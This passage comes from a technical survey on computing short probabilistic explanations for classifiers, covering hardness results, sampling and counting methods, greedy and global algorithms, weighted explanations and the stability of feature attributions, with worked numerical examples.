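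Repeating the pass until it removes nothing would fix this. Every pass except the last removes at least one feature, so n features need at most n + 1 passes. The result is what Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call locally minimal: its precision is at least δ, and removing any single feature would bring the precision below δ. They present a single pass as a way to find such a set, which doesn't always work, as the example shows. However, their programs often start from an abductive explanation instead of the whole input. In this example, that explanation is {1, 3, 4}, and a single pass then does drop feature 4.

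A locally minimal set can still contain a much smaller set that also qualifies. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with three binary features. Their tree returns 0 if exactly one feature is 0, and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1) and δ = 5/8, the precisions are:

| Number of features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
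| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5/8 |

The full input is locally minimal, because freeing any one feature lowers the precision to 1/2. But it isn't subset-minimal, because the empty set also reaches 5/8. Deleting features one at a time can't reach the empty set, since every set in between falls below the threshold. To confirm that a set is subset-minimal, a program may have to rule out all its proper subsets, not just those with one feature fewer.

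Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that linear models don't have this gap if the features are independent, because every locally minimal explanation is then subset-minimal. Suppose a smaller set S′ inside a locally minimal set S also had a precision of at least δ. If any feature in S but not in S′ counted against the label, dropping it from S wouldn't lower the precision, so S wouldn't be locally minimal. If all of these extra features counted in favour of the label, adding them to S′ one by one wouldn't lower the precision either. Adding all but the last would give a set with one feature fewer than S and a precision of at least δ, so again S wouldn't be locally minimal.

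Even for linear models, a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest. At δ = 0.5, trying to delete features 1 to 5 in order returns {3, 4}, but {1} has the same precision of 1/2.

The hitting-set search for a smallest explanation also stops working. It uses each counterexample to rule out every feature set that leaves the changed features free, but a single counterexample doesn't rule out any set when some failures are acceptable.

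### How hard it is to find a smallest set

The known hardness results cover binary features and equally likely completions, and they again describe the worst case.

| Model | Finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| Boolean circuits, and therefore neural networks | NP^PP-hard for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1 |
| Decision trees | NP-hard for every fixed δ with 0 < δ ≤ 1 |
| Linear models | impossible in polynomial time unless every problem in #P is easy |

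Wäldchen and colleagues proved the first result for Boolean circuits, which are combinations of AND, OR and NOT operations. The result extends to neural networks because a ReLU network can simulate any such circuit.

A set somewhat larger than the smallest would still be useful, but finding one can also be hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for circuits can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0. Returning all n features guarantees a factor of n, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can hardly do better than that. This holds even if the set's precision may be somewhat below δ.

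Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, sketches the idea behind the proof. The proof starts with the problem of deciding whether any values of a logical formula's variables make it true. It replaces each variable with the AND of a long block of new features, all set to 1 in the input. If an explanation fixes a whole block, the AND equals 1. If it leaves the block free, the AND is almost always 0, since even 20 random bits are all 1 only about once in a million times. Choosing which blocks to fix therefore amounts to choosing values for the variables.

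The classifier also returns label 1 if every feature in another, much longer block is 1, which ensures that the input itself gets label 1. If some values make the formula true, fixing the right short blocks gives a precise explanation. If none do, a precise explanation must fix nearly all of the long block. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would determine whether the formula can be true, which is NP-hard.

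For a decision tree, a program can compute the precision of any set exactly by adding up the share of completions that follow each branch ending in the right label. Choosing the set is still NP-hard, as Arenas and colleagues proved for every fixed threshold.

They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree and every δ a user might choose. For ordinary abductive explanations, by contrast, deletion solves the same task quickly. Accepting a weaker guarantee can thus make an explanation shorter but much harder to find.

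Kozachinskiy shows that approximation is hard for trees as well. For every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart trees of these two kinds:

- At most n^ε features are enough for a precision of 1 − ε.
- Even a precision of ε takes at least n − n^ε features.

With ε = 0.1, a very short explanation with 90% precision exists in one case, while in the other even 10% precision requires nearly every feature. The result assumes that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes more than quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

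Arenas and colleagues found two kinds of trees for which finding these sets is easier. If every subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, finding even a smallest set takes polynomial time. If the tree is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never change the label from 1 to 0, finding a subset-minimal set takes polynomial time. The argument for linear models works for monotone trees too, because each feature's value counts either for the label or against it, whatever the other features' values are.

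For linear models, computing the precision exactly is the hard part, not choosing the features. Some algorithms avoid this computation by allowing a small error in δ, and can then guarantee a short explanation.

### What exact counting achieves in practice

In 2022, Izza and colleagues looked for locally minimal explanations for models whose completions are easy to count. For decision trees, they used the branch-by-branch count. For naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one score per feature, they rounded the scores to three decimal places and counted the completions with a table of partial sums. They also had the algorithm try the least important features first.

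The table shows the average number of features per explanation for four of the seven decision trees. The column for δ = 1 gives the average length of an ordinary abductive explanation.

| Dataset | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 | Average precision at δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 92.2% |
| Chess endgames | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 95.4% |
| Adult (census) | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 95.2% |
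| Letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 97.8% |

How much the explanation shrinks depends heavily on the model. Allowing up to 10% of completions to change the label removed two thirds of the explanation on Spambase but almost nothing on Letter. Average precision on Letter stayed at 97.8%, well above the 90% threshold, which suggests that freeing one more feature would often have lowered precision sharply.

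Although the worst case is hard, the gap between locally minimal and subset-minimal sets rarely mattered in these trees. Across all seven trees and all three thresholds, at least 96.4% of the locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal. They took about 0.01 seconds or less to compute on average, compared with up to 18 seconds for a smallest explanation, and were at most 0.2 features longer. Results were similar for decision graphs, in which branches can merge again, and the lowest share there was 94.6%.

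For naive Bayes classifiers, Izza and colleagues shortened an explanation only if it exceeded a target length. On a mushroom dataset, abductive explanations averaged 10.3 features. With a target of seven features and δ = 0.95, the average fell to 5.3, with a precision of 96.6% and a runtime of about 1.3 seconds. On a chess dataset, where abductive explanations averaged 12.1 features, 36% of the explanations still exceeded the target of seven.

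### Estimating the precision from samples

Exact counting isn't feasible for larger models. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore estimate the precision at each step of the deletion algorithm. For random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the label, they draw random completions and count how many keep the same label.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from M completions is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2t²M). Setting this bound equal to γ gives the sample size M = ln(2/γ) / (2t²).

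With t = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, one estimate takes 738 completions. A single pass over a model with 34 features makes 34 estimates. The program can keep the total failure probability at 0.05 by allowing each estimate 0.05/34, which raises the number of completions to 1,444 per estimate, or about 49,000 in total. Izza and colleagues divide the failure probability this way, so their confidence level applies to the final explanation and not just to one test.

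The certificate guarantees a precision of at least δ − t, where δ is the threshold and t is the margin. With a threshold of 0.95 and a margin of 0.05, the guaranteed precision is only 0.90. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would raise it to 0.94 but require 25 times as many completions. The certificate doesn't cover local minimality, because sampling errors can cause the algorithm to keep a feature it could have dropped.

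They compared the results with ordinary abductive explanations on 17 datasets, using a threshold of 0.95. Five of them show the range:

| Dataset | Features | Abductive: length | Abductive: time | Probabilistic: length | Precision | Probabilistic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 0.06 s | 2.9 | 0.96 | 6.59 s |
| German credit | 21 | 12.3 | 0.36 s | 3.2 | 0.97 | 5.40 s |
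| Soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 2.05 s | 8.9 | 0.97 | 4.07 s |
| Adult (census) | 12 | 5.6 | 0.19 s | 3.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 s |
| Parity | 10 | 6.8 | 0.23 s | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.38 s |

On Ionosphere, the explanation shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9. The Ionosphere model is probably like the 1,000-feature model, in that many features could change the label together but almost never do so at random. On Parity, the explanation hardly shrank, because the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain features is odd or even. Leaving one of those features free lowers the precision to 1/2, so a high threshold requires nearly the same features as a full guarantee.

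The probabilistic explanations were shorter, but they took longer to compute in all five cases, about 100 times as long on Ionosphere. Proving that no counterexample exists can take less time than estimating how common counterexamples are.

### Counting with a solver

Izza and colleagues also tried approximate model counting, in which a program estimates how many solutions a set of logical constraints has without listing every solution. The constraints describe the classifier, the fixed features and the original label. The estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, with a chosen confidence. Dividing the estimate by the number of completions gives an estimate of the precision.

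They call this a stronger bound than the sampling one because the error is relative to the count. That matters when the precision is low, but here it is close to 1. For a true precision of 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the estimate can be as low as 0.943, compared with 0.94 for sampling with a margin of 0.05. A relative error would be much more informative if the program counted the completions that change the label, since a 1% failure rate would then be estimated at between about 0.95% and 1.05%. In their preliminary tests, the two methods gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97.

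The counter was used on neural networks with binary weights that distinguish two handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.99. For seven pairs of digits, abductive explanations had between 18.6 and 29.7 pixels on average and took about half a second. Probabilistic explanations had between 9.0 and 12.6 pixels but took between 28 and 345 seconds. For the slowest pair, 0 and 8, the program ran out of time on 11 of 100 images. The probabilistic explanations were a third to two thirds smaller than the abductive ones, so a large reduction in size doesn't always require a low threshold.

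### Weighting completions by how likely they are

All these methods treat every completion as equally likely, including combinations that never occur. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, instead learn a distribution from the data, so unrealistic completions count for little. Their model is a probabilistic circuit, which can compute the probability of any partial input exactly and quickly.

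Under a learned distribution, the precision is often hard to compute, even if both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a set of at most k features that maximises the classifier's probability-weighted average score over the completions. For decision forests, a program can compute or closely approximate this average quickly. If several sets tie, Wang and colleagues prefer the one whose feature values are most likely to occur together.

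A high average score also implies a minimum precision. Suppose the classifier returns label 1 when its score is at least T, and no completion scores more than U. Let E be the average score and p the precision. Completions with label 1 score at most U and the others score less than T, so E is less than pU + (1 − p)T. Rearranging gives

p > (E − T) / (U − T).

With T = 0.5, U = 1 and E = 0.9, the precision must be above 0.8.

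Unlike precision, the average score takes the classifier's confidence into account, so the two measures can rank sets differently. If every completion of one set scores 0.6, its precision is 1 and its average score is 0.6. If 80% of the completions of another set score 1 and the rest score 0.1, its precision is 0.8 and its average score is 0.82. The method of Wang and colleagues would choose the second set, but the first is better for a user who only cares whether the label changes.

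Wang and colleagues build the set one feature at a time and keep the best few candidates at each step, so the search may miss the set with the highest average score. On images of the digits 3 and 5, ten pixels were enough for an average precision of 0.99, estimated from 10,000 samples per explanation. Anchors explanations reached only 0.66 in the same test, despite a threshold of 0.95. But the test used the distribution that Wang and colleagues' method was designed for, and Anchors had certified its precision under a different one.

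The census dataset was reduced to 11 features so that the smallest sufficient explanations could be found by brute force. These had 4.3 features on average. Explanations with one well-chosen feature had an average precision of 0.88, those with two had 0.95, and those with three had 0.98. With two features, the standard deviation was 0.08, so the precision was well below 0.95 for some people. Limiting the number of features keeps every explanation short, but the precision varies from person to person.

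## When can a fast algorithm guarantee a short explanation?

The hardness results apply to algorithms that must find a smallest or nearly smallest set for every input and any threshold the user picks. Four groups of researchers each relaxed part of this task and proved that a fast algorithm can solve the relaxed version. One group moves the threshold slightly, another accepts failure on some inputs, a third explains the model's average behaviour, and the last minimises a simpler error that puts an upper limit on the one the user cares about.

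### Linear models: moving the threshold

Barceló and colleagues score each feature of a linear model by how far changing it would move the total against the label, and rank the features by score. In the running example, with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Subercaseaux and colleagues reuse this ranking for probabilistic explanations. It works if each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, because no set of k features then has a higher precision than the top k.

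Fixing features in ranked order never lowers the precision. Fixing a feature with a negative score can lower the precision of other sets, but the ranking puts those features last, after every feature that supports the label is already fixed and no completion can flip the label.

The smallest δ-sufficient reason is therefore the first set in the ranking whose precision reaches δ. Binary search finds it in about log₂ d tests for d features, or about ten tests for 1,000 features.

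Computing a precision exactly is #P-hard, so each test estimates it from random completions. The test can give the wrong result when the true precision is very close to the threshold. In the running example, {1, 3} has a precision of 7/8. If the user sets δ = 7/8, the estimate falls below δ about half the time, however many completions the program draws. When that happens, the program returns {1, 3, 4} instead.

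Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by drawing a threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε. Because the precisions of the ranked sets are fixed, the chance that δ* lands within t of a given one is at most t/ε. With log d tests, choosing t = εγ/log d keeps the total chance of landing that close to any tested precision at about γ. Otherwise, an estimate with an error below t always falls on the same side of δ* as the true precision.

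Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the algorithm returns δ* and a smallest δ*-sufficient reason. It runs in Õ(d/(ε²γ²)) time, where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors.

A user who wants a short explanation can draw the random threshold δ* from between δ − ε and δ. The explanation is no longer than the smallest δ-sufficient reason, and its precision is at least δ − ε. A bank that must not overstate an explanation's precision can draw δ* from between δ and δ + ε, so the precision is at least δ. That explanation may be much longer than the smallest δ-sufficient reason, because a tiny increase in the threshold can multiply the length of the shortest explanation.

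The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the margin t is about 0.0001, and the formula requires roughly 300 million completions per test. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that these settings already take a lot of computation.

Most of this computation is needed to know exactly which threshold the set is smallest for. A user who doesn't need to know that could keep the threshold at δ and estimate each precision only to within ε. By Hoeffding's bound, about 380 completions per test would be enough in the same example. The returned set would have a precision of at least δ − ε, and no shorter set would reach δ + ε.

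The ranking can fail if some feature values are more likely than others. Take two features with weights 3 and 2 and a threshold of 5, so the label is 1 only when both features are 1. Suppose feature 1 equals 1 in 99% of cases and feature 2 equals 1 in half of them. For the input (1, 1), the ranking puts feature 1 first, but fixing it gives a precision of 0.5, while fixing feature 2 instead gives 0.99. Subercaseaux and colleagues expect this case to need new techniques.

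### Black-box models: building one path of a tree

In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) assume only that a program can query the model. Their algorithm works for most inputs, but not all.

The idea comes from decision trees, where the features on the path an input follows are always sufficient for the tree's label. If a tree agrees with the model on nearly all inputs, its paths should also be precise explanations of the model. Such a tree may be far too large to build, since a tree with 30 questions on every path has about a billion leaves. But explaining one input requires only one path, so the algorithm works out those 30 questions without building the rest of the tree. Blanc and colleagues call this implicit learning.

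The algorithm chooses each question by measuring noise sensitivity. It draws a random input, redraws each feature with a small probability p, and records how often the label changes. A feature's score is the average fall in noise sensitivity once its value is known. The algorithm fixes the highest-scoring feature at its value in the input being explained, then repeats the procedure with that feature fixed. After a set number of steps, it estimates the precision of the chosen features from random completions. It returns them if the precision is high enough and otherwise reports that it found no explanation.

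A search guided by this score can find pairs of features that Anchors' greedy search misses. Suppose the label depends only on whether two particular features differ. Fixing any single feature, relevant or not, gives a precision of 1/2, so a search guided by precision may add every irrelevant feature first. With p = 0.1, noise changes the label 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm picks the two relevant features first.

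Let ε be the share of completions that may change the label, and η the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. Let C(f) be the size of the smallest sufficient explanation, averaged over all inputs. The theorem covers binary features and inputs drawn uniformly at random. For at least a share 1 − η of inputs, the algorithm returns a set with

- a precision of at least 1 − ε, and
- a size that is polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/η.

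The size bound doesn't depend on the number of features. The running time does, but only polynomially.

The first part of the proof shows that an accurate tree gives precise explanations for most inputs. Suppose ε = η = 0.1 and the tree disagrees with the model on 0.5% of inputs. At most 5% of inputs can be in leaves where the disagreement exceeds 10%, because otherwise the total disagreement would exceed 0.5%. For inputs in the other leaves, the path has a precision of at least 90%, unless the tree disagrees with the model on that input.

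The proof also depends on a shallow tree existing. Clifford Smyth proved in 2002 that if small sets of features determine the label for most inputs, some shallow tree matches the model on most inputs. This isn't obvious, because the small set may differ from input to input, whereas a tree tests the same feature first on every input. A depth of at most about C(f)²/ε⁹ is enough for the tree to differ from the model on at most a share ε of inputs. Blanc and colleagues had shown earlier that using noise sensitivity to choose which features to test gives a tree nearly as accurate as the best one, with a depth of about (D/ε)³, where D is the depth of the best tree.

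Combining these steps bounds the size of the explanation by roughly C(f)⁶/(εη)³⁰. With ε = η = 0.1, this is 10⁶⁰ times C(f)⁶, far more features than any model has. The theorem shows that explanations needn't grow with the number of features, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular explanation will be.

C(f) can also be large when short probabilistic explanations exist, because it counts the features needed for certainty. In the 1,000-feature model with one weight of 1,000, feature 1 alone nearly always determines the label. It guarantees the label when it is 0, but when it is 1, a guarantee takes 251 features. C(f) is therefore about 126, even though a tree that tests only feature 1 is almost perfectly accurate.

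The hardness proofs don't rule out this algorithm, because they rely on a model with one particular hard input. In Kozachinskiy's sketch, that input gets its label because every feature in a very long block equals 1, which almost never happens in a random input. The algorithm may fail on such an input. Its size bound also uses the average over all inputs, so it gives no guarantee about the smallest set for the input being explained.

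When the algorithm fails, the final precision test will probably catch it. The guarantee for most inputs is therefore about how often users get an explanation, while the test supports each explanation they get with the usual statistical confidence.

More importantly, "most inputs" means most of the 2ᵈ possible combinations of feature values. Real images and loan applications are a tiny fraction of these, so the algorithm could fail on all of them. According to Blanc and colleagues, Smyth's theorem extends to other distributions with independent features, and the link between trees and explanations holds for any distribution. Only the method for choosing questions depends on binary, uniformly random features.

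The explanations also can't contradict one another. If the program reuses its noise estimates, two inputs with the same answers so far get the same next question, so all the paths belong to one tree. Each input follows exactly one path, whereas two Anchors rules with different labels can match the same input.

### Global explanations: averaging over inputs

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues look for a single set of features that works well on average. The global value v(S) of a set S is its precision averaged over random inputs. S is a global δ-sufficient reason if v(S) is at least δ.

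Averaging precision over inputs removes the main obstacle to deletion, which is that fixing another feature can lower the precision. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), fixing feature 2 after feature 1 lowers it. But the average over all inputs with feature 1 equal to 1 rises from 1/2 to 17/32, because other inputs gain more than this one loses.

To see why this always happens, take all the inputs that share certain values on S, and let q be the share of them with label 1. The inputs with label 1 have a precision of q and the others have a precision of 1 − q, so the average precision in this group is

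q² + (1 − q)².

Fixing another feature splits the group in two. If the shares of label 1 in the two parts are q₁ and q₀, and the parts make up fractions P₁ and P₀ of the group, the average rises by

2P₁P₀(q₁ − q₀)²,

which is never negative. In the example, P₁ and P₀ are both 1/2 and the shares are 5/8 and 3/8, so the gain is 1/32.

The function v is monotone, meaning that it never falls when its set grows. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global value is monotone for every classifier and every distribution, even when the features are dependent.

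The table shows the global value in the running example, assuming every input is equally likely. The last two columns give the precision for two inputs with label 1.

| Features fixed | Average over all inputs | Input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | Input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 3 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
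| all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At δ = 0.85, {1, 3} is a global sufficient reason. For the input in the last column, however, only one completion in eight keeps the label when features 1 and 3 are fixed. A global reason describes which features the model relies on overall, but it may explain a particular decision, such as a loan rejection, very poorly.

Bassan and colleagues' first algorithm is a form of deletion. It starts with all features and repeatedly frees the one that lowers v the least, as long as v stays at or above δ. In the example, it frees features 2, 4 and 5 and stops at {1, 3}, because freeing feature 3 would lower v to 0.75. Since v is monotone, if freeing any single remaining feature would take v below δ, freeing several would too. The result is therefore subset-minimal, which deletion can't guarantee for a single input when δ < 1.

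At δ = 1 there is only one subset-minimal global reason, which consists of every feature that ever affects the model's output. At lower thresholds there may be many. For example, the majority function on n features can have about 2ⁿ/√n of them.

Deletion takes polynomial time if a program can compute v quickly, as it can for decision trees with independent features. For any other model, Bassan and colleagues use the recorded rows of a dataset as the distribution and compute v by comparing pairs of rows. Even with such a distribution, finding a subset-minimal reason for one input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

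As with other dataset-based explanations, the result then covers only the recorded inputs. For larger spaces, one could estimate v by sampling, but Bassan and colleagues leave open how large the estimation error can be before the guarantee of minimality fails.

### How close greedy search comes to the smallest set

The second algorithm starts with no features and repeatedly adds the feature that raises v the most until v reaches δ. In the running example, it adds feature 1 and then feature 3. How much larger its result can be than the smallest such set depends on how a feature's contribution changes as the set grows.

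A function is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if the gain from adding a feature never increases as the set grows, and supermodular if the gain never decreases. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global value is supermodular when the features are independent. In the example, feature 4 adds 0.008 when added first and 0.063 when added last.

This can fail without independence. Suppose feature 2 is a copy of feature 1, and the classifier returns the value of feature 1. Adding feature 2 first raises v from 1/2 to 1, but adding it after feature 1 leaves v unchanged.

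For a single input, the precision is neither submodular nor supermodular, even if all inputs are equally likely. Take a classifier that returns 1 when feature 3 is 1 and at least one of features 1 and 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), fixing feature 1 adds 1/8 to the precision if no other feature is fixed, 0 if feature 2 is already fixed, and 1/4 if feature 3 is already fixed.

The value of a global contrastive reason S is the probability that redrawing the features in S, while keeping the others fixed, changes the label of a random input. This equals 1 − v(the features outside S), so it is monotone, like v. When the features are independent, it is submodular, whereas v is supermodular.

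Diminishing returns make greedy search reliable here. Suppose the smallest contrastive reason has k features. Adding all k to the current set would close the gap to δ, and under diminishing returns their separate gains add up to at least that gap. So at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy algorithm adds a feature at least as good, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap.

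It follows from a 1982 theorem by Laurence Wolsey that the greedy set is larger than the smallest one by a factor of at most

O(ln(v_con(all features) / minᵢ v_con({i}))),

where v_con is the contrastive value and the minimum is over single features. For a dataset D, this is O(ln |D|). With 10,000 rows, ln |D| is about 9, although the O leaves out a constant.

For sufficient reasons, the factor has an extra term:

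O(1/(1 − κ) + ln(v(all features) / minᵢ v({i}))).

Here κ is the curvature, which measures how much the gains change. In the usual definition for supermodular functions, 1/(1 − κ) is the largest ratio between a feature's gain when it is added last and its gain when it is added first. In the running example this ratio is 8, for features 2, 4 and 5.

Bassan and colleagues call both factors constant because the dataset is fixed, but the extra term can be infinite. For example, if the label depends on whether two features differ, each feature adds nothing when added first and 1/2 when added last. Greedy search then has no basis for choosing either one over an irrelevant feature, the same failure Blanc and colleagues found in Anchors.

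The theorems behind these factors assume that the distribution comes from a dataset and that its features are independent. Few real datasets have even roughly independent features. Income, age and education, for example, usually vary together. The result on subset-minimal reasons doesn't assume independence, so it applies much more widely.

For a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the shortest for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP. In 2023, Bounia and Koriche used supermodular minimisation to find short probabilistic explanations for single predictions of decision trees. The precision for one input isn't supermodular, so the theory doesn't apply, but Bassan and colleagues note that greedy algorithms of this kind often find good explanations in practice. Subercaseaux and colleagues add that these algorithms are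 much faster than an exact search with a logic solver.

### Weights instead of a set

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) extend a paper from the 2025 UAI conference. They return to explaining single predictions but give each chosen feature a weight, which also lets them explain models that output a number. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. In the explanation, a short credit history adds 11 points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3, which a list of the two features wouldn't show.

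Each feature is −1 or +1, and the model's output f(x) lies between −1 and 1. The explanation is a vector of weights w with at most k non-zero entries, where the user sets k to keep the explanation short. The weighted sum for the explained input x must also equal the model's output, w·x = f(x), a condition the paper calls anchoring.

The paper defines two errors for such an explanation:

- The relevance error compares x with inputs that have the same weighted sum. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that get a different label. If the only way to get the same sum is to match x on all the chosen features, this is 1 minus the precision.
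- The fidelity error measures how well w·z predicts f(z) over all random inputs z. It is the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4.

A user cares about the relevance error, but finding the weights that minimise it is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. The fidelity error is an average, which a program can estimate from samples. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error and prove that the relevance error is bounded by it.

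The random inputs come from a distribution centred on x, in which each feature flips independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). At σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely, and a larger σ keeps them closer to x. For every input x and every anchored explanation with at most k non-zero weights,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

The proof uses anchoring, which sets w·x equal to f(x). If an input z has the same weighted sum as x, then w·z = f(x) too, so comparing f(z) with f(x) is the same as comparing f(z) with w·z. The relevance error is therefore the fidelity error averaged over the group of inputs that share x's weighted sum. In the worst case, all the explanation's errors fall inside this group, and the average error there is the overall fidelity error divided by the group's probability. The group contains every input that matches x on the k chosen features, so its probability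 is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

For k = 5, the factor falls quickly as σ grows:

| σ | Chance that a feature flips | Factor | Fidelity error that ensures a relevance error of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.1 | 0.046 |

A tighter factor comes with a narrower claim. In a model with 20 features, σ = 4 makes about 70% of the random inputs exact copies of x, which always get the same label as x. A low error is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves when several features change.

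The inequality also holds in only one direction, so a small relevance error does not guarantee a small fidelity error. Suppose feature 1 guarantees the label when it is +1, as it is in x, but the label depends on a complicated mix of features when feature 1 is −1. A weight on feature 1 alone has a relevance error of 0. But no short weighted sum predicts the label well when feature 1 is −1, so the fidelity error may be large, and minimising the fidelity error could lead to a different explanation.

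### Every input or most inputs

Blanc and colleagues also approximate the model with a simpler one, using a tree instead of weights, and derive the precision of a single explanation from the approximation's overall accuracy. Their guarantee holds for most inputs, whereas that of Koriche and colleagues holds for every input.

The factor is large when the guarantee covers every input. At σ = 0 it is 2ᵏ, because the inputs that match x on k features may be only one in 2ᵏ, and all the errors could be among them. The same factor applies to a tree, since a leaf at depth k contains one input in 2ᵏ. Blanc and colleagues accept failure on a share η of inputs, which replaces this factor with roughly 1/η. For a path of 30 questions and η = 0.1, the factor is about 10 instead of about a billion. Koriche and colleagues instead keep the factor small by limiting k to about five and staying close to x.

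### An exact and an iterative algorithm

Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error on a set of random samples in two ways. The exact method is a mixed-integer program, in which a yes/no variable for each feature controls whether its weight can be nonzero. It finds the best weights for the samples but can take exponential time.

The samples must also represent the whole distribution. With k = 5, 100 features, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 2.9 million samples, whatever the value of σ. Koriche and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice. The theorem covers all allowed explanations at once, so if the solver stops early, the bound still applies to the error of the best weights found so far.

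The iterative method runs in polynomial time. It starts with all the weight on a constant term. Each round moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest, then replaces them with the closest weights that are anchored and have at most k non-zero values. A known greedy procedure finds these closest weights exactly, without trying every set of k features. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

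Its guarantee is much weaker. Before the factor from the table applies, the best achievable error on the samples is multiplied by up to

1 + 81k cosh²(σ/2),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. For k = 5 and σ = 2 this comes to about 965. Since the relevance error can never exceed 1, the bound then says something only if the best fidelity error is below about 0.0005. It is most informative when some short weighted sum fits the model almost perfectly near x.

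Sampling close to x tightens the inequality but worsens the iterative method's guarantee, because when features rarely flip, the samples carry little information about each feature's effect. One term in the required number of samples is 5.7 times as large at σ = 2 as at σ = 0, and 31 times as large at σ = 3.

Koriche and colleagues compared both methods with LIME and MAPLE on classification and regression tasks. MAPLE also fits a weighted linear model near the input, but uses a random forest to decide which samples count as near. MAPLE always used more than k features and often broke the anchoring condition. LIME kept to k features, but its weighted sum didn't match the model's output for the explained input. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the new methods, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to its freedom to ignore anchoring. Both new methods consistently had a lower relevance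 error than LIME, but they were designed to control that error, so the comparison somewhat favours them.

The exact method proved its weights optimal within seconds on small and medium-sized problems, but not on the largest ones. The iterative method was by far the fastest tested. Its relevance error rarely differed from the exact method's by more than a few hundredths, so the factor of 965 seems to come more from a very pessimistic proof than from how the algorithm usually behaves.

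## Can sampling certify that an explanation is stable?

LIME and SHAP score features, and users often take the top-scoring ones as the explanation. Users can test it by hiding every other feature and checking whether the model still returns the same label. An explanation can pass this test and still be fragile. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show a photo that a vision model labels "goldfish", both in full and when only the top 25% of SHAP's features are visible. Revealing one more square patch of the photo changes the label to "axolotl". They call an explanation stable if revealing more of the input never changes the label.

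### Hard and soft stability

Hiding a feature here means setting it to 0, which blanks out a patch of an image. An addition is a set of hidden features restored to their real values. An explanation S is hard stable with radius r if the model gives the same label to S alone and to S with any addition of up to r features. The stability rate at radius r is the share of these additions that keep the label, and soft stability means this rate is high. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced soft stability. Xue and colleagues had earlier called hard stability "incremental stability".

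Suppose a linear model has weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and threshold 5, and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The set {1} alone scores 5 and gets label 1. Revealing feature 5 without feature 4 lowers the score to 4 and flips the label. Revealing features 2 and 3 doesn't change the score, because both are 0 in the input.

| Radius | Possible additions | Additions that keep the label | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
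| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 72.7% |
| 3 | 15 | 11 | 73.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 75.0% |

The explanation {1} is not hard stable even at radius 1. Its stability rate falls and then rises as the radius grows, because feature 4 offsets feature 5 and larger additions are more likely to contain both.

The set {1, 4} is hard stable at every radius. It scores 7 alone, and revealing feature 5 lowers this only to 6. Yet it isn't a sufficient explanation over all binary inputs, because turning feature 3 on would lower the input's score from 6 to 3. The stability test doesn't cover this case, since feature 3 is 0 whether hidden or visible.

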